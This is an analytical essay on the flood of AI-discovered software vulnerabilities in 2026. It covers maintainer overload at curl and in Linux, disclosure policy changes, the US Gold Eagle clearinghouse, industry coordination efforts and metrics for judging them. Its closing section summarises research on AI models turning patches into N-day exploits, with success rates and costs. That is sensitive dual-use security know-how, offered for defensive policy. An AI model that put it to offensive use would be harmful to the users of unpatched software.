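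| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that have been patched has doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the number still unpatched has tripled. Over those 23 weeks, the total number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the total number of patches by about 23.

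The queue of candidates awaiting review before they can be reported is even longer. The outside firms had reviewed 5,008 candidates by 26 August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026), and 6,376 by 2 November, or about 140 a week. VulnCheck's counts imply that the models were adding well over 1,000 a week in roughly the same period. If the models stopped today, the firms would need almost four years to get through the candidates that nobody has reviewed or passed on. Anthropic says human review limits its rate, and in May it had already named the human capacity to triage, report, and design and deploy patches as the bottleneck.

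The patched share makes the problem look somewhat worse than it is. More than half of the 5,087 reports seem to have gone out after early September, judging by the ledger count in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), so most maintainers were still well inside the 90-day window. The share could rise a good deal without anyone working faster. The dashboard may also miss some patches that maintainers released quietly. On the other hand, Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the project releases a fix, even if no user has installed it.

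VulnCheck's review, also by Patrick Garrity, is harsher. Garrity counts 217 fixes, only 15 more than in September, and calls the numbers damning. His count comes from Anthropic's separate ledger of individual findings, where fewer entries are marked "fixed" than the dashboard's total of 629. He also takes a jump in duplicates, from two to 1,670, as a sign that other people find and fix the flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings.

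Anthropic found that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates, and it cut three of its totals in November as a result. Some maintainers must have spent time on the same flaw twice because Anthropic hadn't merged the duplicates in its own list. Duplicates make up more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries, not counting any overlap with flaws that other companies' models find.

### The same flood from the maintainers' side

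The people who maintain curl, the data-transfer tool, publish unusually detailed accounts of their workload. Their lead developer, Stenberg (2025), wrote in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* that they were getting three or four security reports a week in September 2025. A team of seven assessed them, and each report took from hours to several days. Stenberg (2026) described about ten new reports a day in *Daniel's week October 24, 2026*. That was a bad week rather than an average one, but the rate was about twenty times the earlier one. Even if each report took only four hours, 70 a week would keep all seven people busy full time, and they also have to develop curl.

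In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) described the key maintainers as strained and "brought to the brink of what we can muster". Earlier that month, Stenberg's slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), listed 28 overloaded projects, including Firefox, Python, git and the Linux kernel. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches, according to the company's May report, as quoted by longform.social.

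Linux kernel releases 6.9 to 6.19 each fixed about 500 flaws with CVE numbers. From Linux 7.0 on, each release fixed more than 1,000, and Linux 7.2 fixed more than 1,500. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), a report on a Russian Linux news site, takes these numbers from a chart by Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. As a precaution, the kernel's developers give a CVE number to almost any fix that might matter for security, so many of these flaws may not be dangerous, but somebody still had to review every fix. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quoted maintainers as "completely overwhelmed".

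The worldwide count of CVE records has risen too. Numbering authorities published about 48,000 in 2025. The count for the first half of 2026 was 45% higher than for the previous six months, according to The Next Web, and by 9 November VulnCheck had counted 93,450 for the year. CISA's plan for the CVE programme had given a figure of just over 67,000 in late September. If both used the same counting rules, the weekly rate more than doubled in the autumn, but they may well have counted differently. Most of the rise can't be attributed to Anthropic, since VulnCheck could link only 442 of the year's records to it.

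In November, Linus Torvalds, the creator of the Linux kernel, saw signs that the flood of kernel patches prompted by AI had peaked, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). This is plausible because old code contains a limited number of mistakes, and many of the flaws now being found are years old. But each better model may find mistakes that the last one missed, and Stenberg expects the load to increase further before it slows.

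### Good reports take longer than bad ones

In 2025, most complaints about AI-generated reports were that the reports were nonsense. Stenberg's slides describe one that named a nonexistent function and included an invented debugging session for a crash that never happened. The curl project stopped paying rewards for reports on 1 February 2026, after spending a lot of time telling people that the flaws they reported weren't real.

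Stenberg (2026) wrote in *ignore the slop* that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. All of the hundreds of reports curl had received in recent months involved AI to some extent, and most were accurate. Many included working reproducers, which reporters used to find difficult to create.

The best test so far is what happened when curl joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. On 5 November an automated email announced 45 vulnerabilities, none of which Anthropic's outside firms had checked. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, published the maintainers' verdicts two weeks later:

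- Five were vulnerabilities, all of low severity.
- 36 were ordinary bugs.
- Three were not bugs at all.
- One had the matter backwards, and its suggested change would have introduced the flaw it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) pointed to a real mistake in the code, but only 11% were vulnerabilities by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. The 91% is close to the 94% of candidates that outside firms confirmed as valid on Anthropic's dashboard, where a "valid" finding may also be a duplicate or something the maintainer will never fix. The accuracy rate of AI reports therefore depends heavily on whether it counts all real mistakes or only vulnerabilities.

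This largely settles a disagreement between two experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive in August. Dan Lorenc, the head of the software security company Chainguard, called the worry about validation "probably a bit outdated" because organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense. Moussouris maintains that validation and fixing are still largely human work. Lorenc is right about invented flaws, since a maintainer can dismiss a report as soon as the function it names turns out to be missing. But Moussouris is right about the decisions people must make once a flaw proves real, which is where the time now goes. An accurate report needs a severity rating, a fix, a test and perhaps a public notice, and Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take more time.

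Reviewing the findings of an AI scan can cost far more than the scan. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 before anyone fixed anything. Contrast sells security tools, and the half-hour is its own assumption, but even at three minutes each, the review would cost about forty times as much as the scan.

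Some AI-found flaws are far more serious than curl's. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google* that the company's researchers found AI-discovered vulnerabilities more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's machine. This is compatible with curl's results, since curl is one of the most heavily examined programs in the world and its worst mistakes have probably already been fixed. Serious flaws also take far more time to handle. In 2026 the security company Calif, working with an OpenAI model, found a critical flaw in PHP, a language that runs much of the web. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by maintainers, researchers and security companies to deal with it and a related flaw. The company Wiz had independently reported both. PHP's maintainers still led the fixes, and a project with 40 trivial reports open may be slow to notice the one that needs this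 much work.

### Shorter deadlines and public repairs

AI developers have some control over the queue, because they decide how many reports to send and when to publish. OpenAI's disclosure policy of June 2025 set no fixed deadline by default. Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days. Its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts this to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. It will publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45.

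Anthropic argues that the old window assumed that fixes moved at human speed and that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that neither is true any more. Its claim about independent discovery is well supported, and the PHP flaws are an example. Its claim that fixes now move faster is doubtful for the projects under most strain, since by November maintainers had patched only one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported. Some reports of serious flaws had already passed the 90-day limit without Anthropic publishing them, and it is now giving those maintainers 30 more days.

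Under the policy, Anthropic will agree on a pace with maintainers before sending a large batch, attach a patch or workaround where it can, and allow more time for critical infrastructure and flaws in technical standards. The new deadlines also don't apply to findings that no human has reviewed, including those from OSS Scanner. That exception is sensible, but it creates an odd incentive, because a company that skips human review also avoids the deadlines.

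Curl's maintainers have instead given up secrecy for most flaws. Since 26 October they have handled low- and medium-severity reports in public, where anyone can help assess them or write a fix. Over 90% of the reports they get fall below high severity. Rudra (2026) reported in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that, as of Linux 7.4, kernel developers also send AI-found bugs through the ordinary public process with no embargo. The argument is that AI tools keep finding the same bugs, so secrecy mostly delays the fix. Pogorelec (2026) noted in *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules* that the new guide also covers follow-ups and fixes for such bugs.

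Working in public removes the embargo's paperwork, lets other finders see that somebody has already reported a flaw, and brings in more people to check and fix. But attackers can read the reports too. That risk seems worth taking for curl's low-severity flaws, but it is greater for the kernel, where an attacker can sometimes combine several modest flaws to take full control of a machine, as Mythos Preview did.

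### How far AI-written patches can help

If AI models could write reliable patches as quickly as they find flaws, most of this problem would disappear. Early results were promising. DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest that ended in August 2025. The organisers planted flaws in real open-source programs, and the finalists' automatic systems found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. Two months later, Google said its CodeMender tool had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects in half a year, with a person reviewing each one before it went out.

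ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had a low success rate when they had to patch six serious, complicated flaws in a later, harder test. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, who work for the password-manager company 1Password, describe the test in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*. They varied how many attempts the models got, whether an automatic checker gave them feedback, and how accurate the information in the request was. A patch counted as a success only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and changed nothing else about how the program behaved. The models often blocked only some of the ways to exploit a flaw, or added a fragile check that passed the tests but left the underlying mistake in place.

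For example, the researcher's exploit for the clinics' upload program uses a file name containing two dots, which means "go up one folder". A patch that rejects any name with two dots stops her exploit, so an automatic test that reruns it passes, but an attacker can still get in by typing the full path from the top of the disk. Rerunning an exploit gives excellent evidence that a flaw exists but much weaker evidence that a patch has fixed it, so automatic checking helps more with *c* than with *f*. Human programmers also write incomplete patches, such as Apache's first one for Log4j.

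Six deliberately difficult flaws are weak evidence about the thousands of simple ones, and newer models have come out since. Curl's experience lies somewhere in between. Some patches that came with the 45 reports were almost exactly what the maintainers needed, but more often a person had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Eleven of the 41 real mistakes were still unfixed after two weeks. Stenberg says the fix is usually quick once someone has understood the problem, so for curl an attached patch saves the quicker part of the work.

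Maintainers also face a separate queue of AI-written fixes to review. The curl project now limits each contributor to two open proposals at a time, after a steep rise in changes made with AI, some from people who don't seem to understand what they are submitting. AI-written fixes have been more welcome in the Linux kernel. Linus Torvalds credited them with most of the progress in the latest version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. BPF, the part of the kernel that runs small add-on programs, received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. If other projects see the same, maintainers will shift from writing patches to reviewing them, which is less work but still requires someone who knows the code.

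The biggest increases in repairs have come from organisations that own the code and can assign paid staff to fix it. Mozilla released 61 security fixes for its Firefox browser in February 2026, 76 in March and 423 in April, after it began working with Mythos Preview, as Cyber Daily (2026) reported. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026), though an "issue" may be much smaller than a vulnerability in a public program. OpenAI is building what it calls a Defense Factory to find, check and fix flaws in its own systems continuously, and OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a recent sprint that took more than 250 people. Two volunteers with the same models would get more done than before, but their time would still be limited, and funding a third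 person would probably help their users more than another scan.

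## Gold Eagle, the US clearinghouse for AI-found flaws

The US government's response to this overload began with section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, in which President Trump gave the Treasury Secretary 30 days from 2 June 2026 to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The clearinghouse was to coordinate who scans which software, find flaws and confirm they are real, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. On 14 July, twelve days after the deadline, the White House (2026) announced it as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun taking in and prioritising flaws.

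The order came with no budget and applies "subject to the availability of appropriations". The July announcement described Gold Eagle as using the government's existing authorities and resources. Section 2(e) directed the White House budget office to look for spare grant money, but only for applicants developing AI tools to detect vulnerabilities, and detection is the one step that already has plenty of capacity. Section 2(f) may help more because it expanded a federal hiring route for cybersecurity specialists, though it doesn't reserve any of them for the clearinghouse.

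### Who runs it

Treasury leads Gold Eagle, and the order directs it to consult the National Cyber Director, CISA and the NSA. The NSA takes part on behalf of the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. It is an awkward partner in a programme to repair flaws, because it sometimes wants to keep a flaw for its own use.

Accounts differ on who runs Gold Eagle day to day. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* placed it inside Treasury, with the other agencies in support. The law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as its managers. In a 14 August fact sheet quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, CISA said it was helping to run the clearinghouse and called Gold Eagle "a software capability" for receiving, validating and merging AI-enabled reports.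 That sounds much smaller than the "new operational model for cyber defense" described in the July announcement.

News reports also differ on the software. Officials said in July that they had worked on the intake platform with Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the parent of CERT/CC. CyberScoop called it a new platform named "VINTS", while Cybersecurity Dive identified it as VINCE, which CERT/CC had opened in 2020 and CISA already used for its own cases. "VINTS" was most likely a mishearing of VINCE-NT, the replacement for VINCE that CISA launched two months later, which would explain why some reporters thought the platform was new.

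It is harder to tell how Gold Eagle and VINCE fit together:

- K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), another law firm's analysis, describes Gold Eagle as a separate platform that collects AI-generated reports and sends selected ones to VINCE.
- GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* puts Gold Eagle inside VINCE.
- Paul Ruggiero of the Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE itself would take in reports "at AI scale", sort them with automation and AI, and deliver them to CERT/CC.

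The first version seems the most likely. CISA tells people with traditional reports to keep using VINCE, which only makes sense if Gold Eagle has its own way to submit reports. The first version also fits Jamison's (2026) account in *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, where reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure lead to new cases in VINCE.

All these descriptions predate CISA's move to VINCE-NT. According to a notice on the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*, anyone who wants CISA to act on a report has had to use the new platform since 17 November, while CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old one. The notice doesn't mention Gold Eagle, and it is not publicly clear which platform Gold Eagle now feeds. CISA manages its own cases on VINCE-NT, so the platform may determine whose analysts read the reports.

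The accounts also disagree on who may submit flaws. Cybersecurity Dive reported that anyone could report them to the programme through VINCE, but *Gold Eagle Initiative*, by the law firm McDonald Hopkins, stated that Gold Eagle was not currently available for public use. Both could be right if the public can use VINCE but only chosen participants can use the channel for bulk AI reports. The administration has not identified those participants, though Anthropic has said it would join.

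Banks and AI companies both have reasons to hesitate before taking part. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) quotes a lawyer who warned that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by submitting flaws. Whether it would depends largely on the 2015 sharing law. The Record reported that in June, the month of the order, the administration forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model offline over security worries, then relented some weeks later. In July, officials named Mythos as one of the models that would search for flaws.

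Katie Moussouris, who is known for her work on disclosure standards and is one of Gold Eagle's most quoted critics, thinks Treasury is the wrong agency to lead it. She told Cybersecurity Dive that vulnerability coordination depends on trust. Finders, maintainers and software makers have built trust with CERT/CC over decades, and they have working relationships with CISA. Treasury has no such relationships and had never had this kind of role. The case for Treasury is that large banks were among the first users of Mythos, so the department already regulated or knew many of the organisations that had AI findings to share.

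That is a fair reason to have Treasury recruit banks, but a much weaker one for putting it in charge of a programme that officials say will concentrate on open-source software, since the volunteers who maintain a file-upload library have probably never dealt with the department. Moussouris's objection matters less if CISA and CERT/CC handle the cases, as they seem to. Relying on Carnegie Mellon also complicates a Treasury-led programme, because the Defense Department sponsors the university's Software Engineering Institute, and K&L Gates points out that such an institute can work for other agencies only under limited conditions.

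The arrangement may also change again. By late November the White House was reorganising its cyber policy and operations after a leadership shake-up, according to Federal News Network's *Treasury FinCEN systems latest to be hit by cyber incident* (2026).

### Avoiding duplicate scans

Suppose a bank, a hospital group and an AI company all run the same model over the upload library used in 200 products. Together they pay three times for much the same list of flaws, and the library's two maintainers may receive every report three times. In a coordinated system, each participant would say what it planned to scan, and the clearinghouse would divide up the work. A senior White House official told reporters that Gold Eagle would keep people from wasting resources on the same vulnerabilities. The government hasn't explained how participants will share their plans or who will decide when two want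 to scan the same software.

"Deconfliction only works on the people inside the tent," Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive. Researchers outside the clearinghouse will keep scanning what they like and writing directly to maintainers. Supporters would have to reply that the participants include the heaviest users of the best models, which is plausible but impossible to check while the list of participants is secret. Moussouris does expect some benefit, since participants could waste less computing time and federal agencies could at least stop duplicating one another's scans.

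Computing time costs little compared with reviewing the results, though. In the Contrast Security example, the review would have cost hundreds of times as much as the scan, so eliminating two redundant scans saves very little unless it also eliminates their reports. A second scan may also be useful, because another model may find what the first one missed, as Mythos Preview did in curl. A shared record of who has scanned which version, and with which model, would therefore be more useful than a rule against repeating scans.

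Even a shared record has a drawback, because a bank that lists the programs it wants to scan also tells the other participants which programs it runs.

### Checking and merging reports

CISA has described this function more clearly than the others. Gold Eagle takes in reports of AI-found flaws, checks them and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify for coordinated disclosure then become cases in VINCE. If the bank, the hospital group and the AI company each report the flaw in the upload library, the maintainers should get one report with the best reproducer of the three.

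CISA has not published its method for recognising duplicates, which can be hard to spot because two organisations may describe the same flaw differently. The bank might report that a file landed in the wrong folder, and the hospital group that a stranger took over the server. One reliable test is to fix the flaw described in one report and then run the reproducer from the other. If the reproducer no longer works, the two reports probably describe the same flaw. Software can run this test on open-source programs, since anyone can obtain and change the code. For commercial programs, Gold Eagle would usually need the maker's help, so merging is likely to work best for open-source software.

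A way to submit reports in bulk would be an improvement in itself. The CERT Coordination Center form asks for a product, a version, a description of up to 20,000 characters and one file of up to 10 megabytes. That suits a researcher with one flaw to report, but not a company such as Anthropic, with about 150 reports a week.

The obvious weak point is the human work that follows automated sorting. Moussouris said CERT/CC didn't have the funding for enough analysts to handle a programme of this size, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that reports might wait weeks or months for review. The Software Engineering Institute replied that automation and AI will analyse and rank the reports before CERT/CC sees them. That would save time on false and duplicate reports, but an analyst would still have to find the right maker, get an answer, settle a date and deal with anyone who objects to it.

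This work could pile up quickly. CISA's vulnerability response team was handling 360 to 400 cases at a time in August, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy. By November, Anthropic alone had reported 4,458 flaws that maintainers had not yet patched. If just a tenth of those needed a government coordinator, they would more than double CISA's caseload. This comparison is rough because it leaves out the added capacity of CERT/CC's analysts and the flaws that other AI companies have to report.

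CISA seems to know that it can't handle every flaw, and it presents Gold Eagle as a supplement to private disclosure work. Dan Lorenc, the head of Chainguard, expects most finders to keep going to the maintainer first and to use the clearinghouse when a flaw needs national coordination. Most flaws would then never reach Gold Eagle. This limit is sensible and would probably make the analyst shortage manageable, but it would leave Gold Eagle far short of coordinating AI-found flaws in general.

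### Ranking repairs

The third function is to decide the order in which confirmed flaws should be repaired, using whatever the government knows about attackers. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* recounts that CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization" at the Black Hat conference in August. CISA and CERT/CC already share a method for sorting flaws by urgency. But two weeks after the launch, K&L Gates found no published guidance on how Gold Eagle would set its priorities, and the August fact sheet added little.

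Moussouris doubts that one patching order can suit every organisation. In Luta Security's analysis, she concludes that two, and possibly three, of the four criteria in CISA's latest patching directive for federal agencies depend on the organisation. A flaw in a payment program might be the most urgent problem at a bank and irrelevant at a hospital that doesn't use the program. If Gold Eagle gave both the same patching order, that order would be wrong for at least one of them.

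This objection holds for the order in which organisations install patches, but much less for the order in which maintainers write them. The two volunteers who maintain the upload library can work on only one fix at a time, and whichever they finish first goes to all 200 products. They don't know which hospitals use the library or which gangs are attacking hospitals this month, but the government may know both. Cybersecurity Dive considered this the government's main advantage, because it can see what foreign states and criminal groups are after and use that knowledge to give developers a list of what to fix first.

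Such a ranking would be valuable even if nobody outside the government could see all the reasons for it. But maintainers would have to trust it, and a volunteer told to urgently fix a seemingly minor flaw because of secret evidence may reasonably want some explanation. Gold Eagle would be more convincing if it published how often attackers later exploited the flaws it had ranked highest.

### Getting fixes written and delivered

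In July, the senior official said that a team of government and industry engineers was working to "triage, prioritize, and fix" vulnerabilities. This could be the most valuable part of the programme, because overloaded projects lack people to write and test patches. It is also among the least documented parts, as the government has not disclosed how many engineers there are, who pays them, or whether any maintainer has accepted a patch from them.

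Once a fix exists, Gold Eagle is supposed to pass it on to software makers, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Experts who spoke to Cybersecurity Dive liked this function best. They saw several things a clearinghouse could do beyond forwarding notices:

- It could tell the operator of an industrial system that can't take the patch how to reduce the risk in some other way, for example by cutting the machine off from the internet.
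- It could publicise patches that users have written for old versions their makers no longer support.
- It could explain to a small utility what a flaw would let an attacker do to its equipment.

Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, made a similar point to GovCIO Media & Research. Small operators such as local governments may not be able to find or fix these problems alone, so they stand to gain the most from information a large bank could work out for itself.

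Participation is voluntary, so Gold Eagle can't order a company to write a patch or a clinic to install one. CISA can set binding deadlines for civilian federal agencies, but those powers are older than the clearinghouse and generally don't cover private companies. An article in Cybersecurity Dive suggested that Gold Eagle could still push the industry to patch much faster. It cited the security company Mandiant, which said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. Publicity might shorten that gap for large vendors with reputations to protect, but White House pressure is unlikely to speed up a small vendor that can't find an engineer.

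Sharing information about unpatched flaws is a separate problem. In July, officials said they were still building a system to distribute vulnerabilities to those concerned without leaks. Early warning could let a hospital switch off the vulnerable upload function while the maintainers work on a fix. But every organisation that receives the warning could leak it, and if only participants are warned, clinics outside the programme would be exposed to any leak without warning. The KRACK episode suggests keeping the group small and telling it late. There is no public description of who would qualify.

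### A store of unpatched flaws

A clearinghouse has to collect reports in one place to check, merge and rank them. Moussouris asked why an attacker would go after more than a thousand projects and companies if "you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". Good AI reports include reproducers, so an attacker who copied the collection would get a working way to trigger each flaw, already checked and sorted by severity.

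Past incidents at CISA and Treasury give some reason to worry, because they show that both agencies can lose control of sensitive systems. Luta Security noted that access keys for CISA's Amazon cloud accounts sat in a public code repository for six months. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Treasury's financial crimes bureau takes systems offline after hack* that the bureau, FinCEN, took systems offline in November and did not disclose what information the attackers might have obtained. Nothing public connects either incident to Gold Eagle, and Treasury doesn't necessarily hold the reports, since VINCE belongs to Carnegie Mellon and VINCE-NT to CISA.

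However, stores of unpatched flaws already exist. VINCE has held them since 2020, and Anthropic's list of 37,966 candidate flaws would also be an attractive target. Gold Eagle adds to the existing risk because it creates another copy and combines findings from several companies. Whether the extra risk is worth taking depends on how much faster Gold Eagle gets the flaws fixed.

On average, the number of unpatched flaws in the store equals the number arriving each week multiplied by the number of weeks each one stays. With 100 arrivals a week, a thief would find about 1,300 flaws if each stayed 13 weeks, but about 400 if each stayed four. The analyst shortage is therefore also a security problem, because delays leave more flaws in the store to steal.

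Moussouris recommends strictly controlling who can see what and planning for a breach. Gold Eagle could also keep reproducers apart from the rest of the reports, on machines with no internet connection, and delete them once a patch has been out for a while. It couldn't rely on fingerprints alone, as Anthropic does in public, because two differently worded reports of the same flaw produce completely different fingerprints, so somebody has to be able to read both. The government hasn't said which protections it uses, and publishing the full details would help attackers, but an independent review with a published summary would reassure companies deciding whether to submit anything.

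### Akrites, Athena and Lightwell

At least three industry programmes for handling AI-found flaws appeared at about the same time as Gold Eagle. According to Luta Security, Akrites coordinates disclosure, Athena orchestrates findings, and Lightwell sells the fix.

| | Who is behind it | Main job | Overlap with Gold Eagle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akrites | The Linux Foundation, with support from Anthropic, Microsoft and other technology companies | Helps open-source projects identify and handle flaws | Merging reports and coordinating disclosure |
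| Athena | Chainguard, with partners including Cisco, Cloudflare and JPMorgan Chase | Coordinates findings about open-source software among companies | Avoiding duplicate work and merging reports |
| Lightwell | IBM and Red Hat | Sells fixes to customers | Writing and distributing fixes |
| Gold Eagle | US government, with unnamed companies | All of these, plus ranking by national risk | |

The Linux Foundation is a non-profit that hosts many open-source projects, so Akrites probably has the best access to the maintainers. Athena's partners run a great deal of open-source software and have a direct interest in getting it repaired. Lightwell has paying customers, so it can fund engineers steadily, but IBM and Red Hat have less reason to repair a program that none of those customers use. The memberships also overlap. According to Cybersecurity Dive, Akrites and Athena involve AI developers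 and participants in both Project Glasswing and Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for defenders. If Anthropic finds a flaw in the upload library, it could tell the maintainers, Akrites, Gold Eagle or all three.

Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding-security company Corridor, thinks Gold Eagle is unnecessary. "The private sector is doing a great job here," he told Cybersecurity Dive. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at the Department of Homeland Security, couldn't see why the government needed a separate clearinghouse instead of giving more resources to existing ones. Stamos also argued that the job belongs with CISA, which Congress made responsible for raising awareness of vulnerabilities. In his view, the Trump administration hollowed out the agency, ended an important mechanism for working with companies and froze many partnerships. He would rehire the staff and rebuild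 those relationships.

"A great job" is generous, since most of the flaws Anthropic had reported by November still had no patch. But the shortage is mostly of people to write and review fixes, so another coordinator wouldn't necessarily help. The best argument for a government role is its knowledge of what hostile states and criminal groups are trying to do, the one thing the companies can't supply. CISA could provide that through Akrites or Athena without running a competing intake, so Stamos's second argument is stronger than his first. Most of the public work needed here looks like work for a properly staffed CISA.

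Lorenc, who runs one of the industry efforts, was more relaxed about the overlap. He hopes the efforts can all work together and expects that for every flaw there will be "some flowchart about who you tell in what order". Nobody seems to have published such a flowchart yet. A minimal version would name one coordinator for each flaw and have everyone else send their duplicates to that coordinator. Without such a flowchart, a maintainer could receive separate merged reports of the same flaw from Gold Eagle, Akrites and Athena, because each had removed duplicates only within its own system.

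States are also adding to the number of reported flaws. On 10 August, Governor Gavin Newsom announced California's AI Cyber Defense Program, which is meant to help detect vulnerabilities, harden networks and respond to incidents in both state systems and critical infrastructure. New York's Department of Financial Services recommends that the firms it regulates review whether they need to find and fix flaws faster, but it hasn't proposed a programme to do this for them. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, which describes both, predicts that such state initiatives will lead people to find more flaws and find them faster. A California agency that scans its own systems will mostly find flaws in software that other states also use, so its results should go through the same merging process.

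### How to tell whether it works

By early December 2026, almost five months after the launch, there were no public figures on how many reports Gold Eagle had received, confirmed or merged, or how many fixes had resulted. The main evidence of activity is still the July statement that intake had begun. The programme may have made progress that isn't visible, because unfinished cases have to stay private. But totals can be published without revealing the flaws, as Anthropic does for its own findings.

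Moussouris advised the government to establish a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". She suggested measuring the share of flaws that get fixed, how long a patch takes, and how often the same mistake comes back. These measures cover the end of the process, but each of Gold Eagle's functions could have its own, and a few already have rough figures for comparison.

| What to measure | Rough starting point |
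|---|---|
| Share of participants' scans that repeat the same version with the same model | None public |
| Share of reports reaching maintainers that repeat a known flaw | Over a fifth of the entries in Anthropic's ledger were duplicates |
| Share of forwarded reports that maintainers accept as vulnerabilities | 5 of 45 in curl's batch from OSS Scanner |
| Time from submission to an open case | None public; CISA's team had 360 to 400 cases open in August |
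| Share of flaws later attacked that Gold Eagle had ranked near the top | None public |
| Share of reported flaws that maintainers have patched | 12% of Anthropic's by 2 November, many of them recent reports |
| Time between a working exploit and a patch | Patch seven days later on average, according to Mandiant in March |
| Share of affected machines with the patch after 30 days | None public |

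The number of reports Gold Eagle receives would be the easiest figure to publish and the least informative, because it will rise as long as AI models keep finding flaws. The share of reports that maintainers accept is more informative, but Gold Eagle could raise it by forwarding only the most obvious cases, so it would also have to publish how many genuine flaws it turned away.

Patches could arrive faster in 2027 than in 2026 even if Gold Eagle had no effect. Anthropic's shorter disclosure deadlines start in January, models are getting better at writing patches, and the stock of old mistakes may be running down. Comparing the two years would therefore be less informative than comparing flaws that went through Gold Eagle with similar ones that finders reported directly to maintainers in the same months. Even then, the clearinghouse will tend to look worse than it is because it will get the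 hardest cases.

The shortage of analysts offers a way around this. If Gold Eagle can't handle every low- or medium-severity report, it could choose by lottery which ones get a coordinator and send the rest directly to the maintainers. The two groups would be alike on average, so any large difference in how quickly patches appeared would be due to the clearinghouse. Serious flaws would stay out of the lottery. CISA would need to record little more than the dates of each report and patch, and its coordination platforms presumably store the report dates already.

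## Deciding what to patch first, and getting patches installed

A patch doesn't protect a computer until someone installs it. In the clinic example, 4,000 of the 10,000 clinics were still running the old upload program eight days after the patch came out. Security specialists call a flaw at this stage an N-day, because it has been public for some number of days, N. N-days already caused a large share of real-world harm before AI models made them much easier to exploit.

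### From a patch to an exploit

Patch diffing means comparing the old and new versions of a program to locate the flaw. In the clinics' program, it would reveal the new check on file names. The attacker then has to find an input that reaches the unchecked code, make the old version fail, and turn the failure into control of the machine. Commercial programs take longer because their makers usually publish only machine code, so the attacker has to reconstruct what it does.

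Turning a patch into a working exploit used to take a specialist weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft's patch, and in a 2020 analysis by Mandiant, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more to exploit. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how much Anthropic's models shorten the work. For Firefox, Mythos Preview got the changed source code. For Windows, it got the compiled versions, the output of standard reverse-engineering tools and Microsoft's short public notice. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on the Linux kernel with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max.

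| | Patches tested | Flaws the model could trigger | Working exploits | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 18 | 14 | 8 | First exploit in under an hour, all eight in about 12 hours |
| Windows kernel | 21 | 18 | 8 | $15,700 for the eight exploits |
| Linux kernel | 100 | 56 | Not tested | 12 minutes and $2.49 per success, on average |

These exploits are not complete attacks. The Firefox ones ran against the browser's JavaScript engine alone, and an attack on the whole browser would have to get past more defences. The Windows ones give an ordinary account full control, so the attacker must already have access to the machine. The Linux test measured only crashes, and counting the failed runs raises the cost to about $7 per success. Anthropic has an interest in its models looking powerful, but the Linux result supports the same conclusion and comes from university researchers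 using a competitor's older model.

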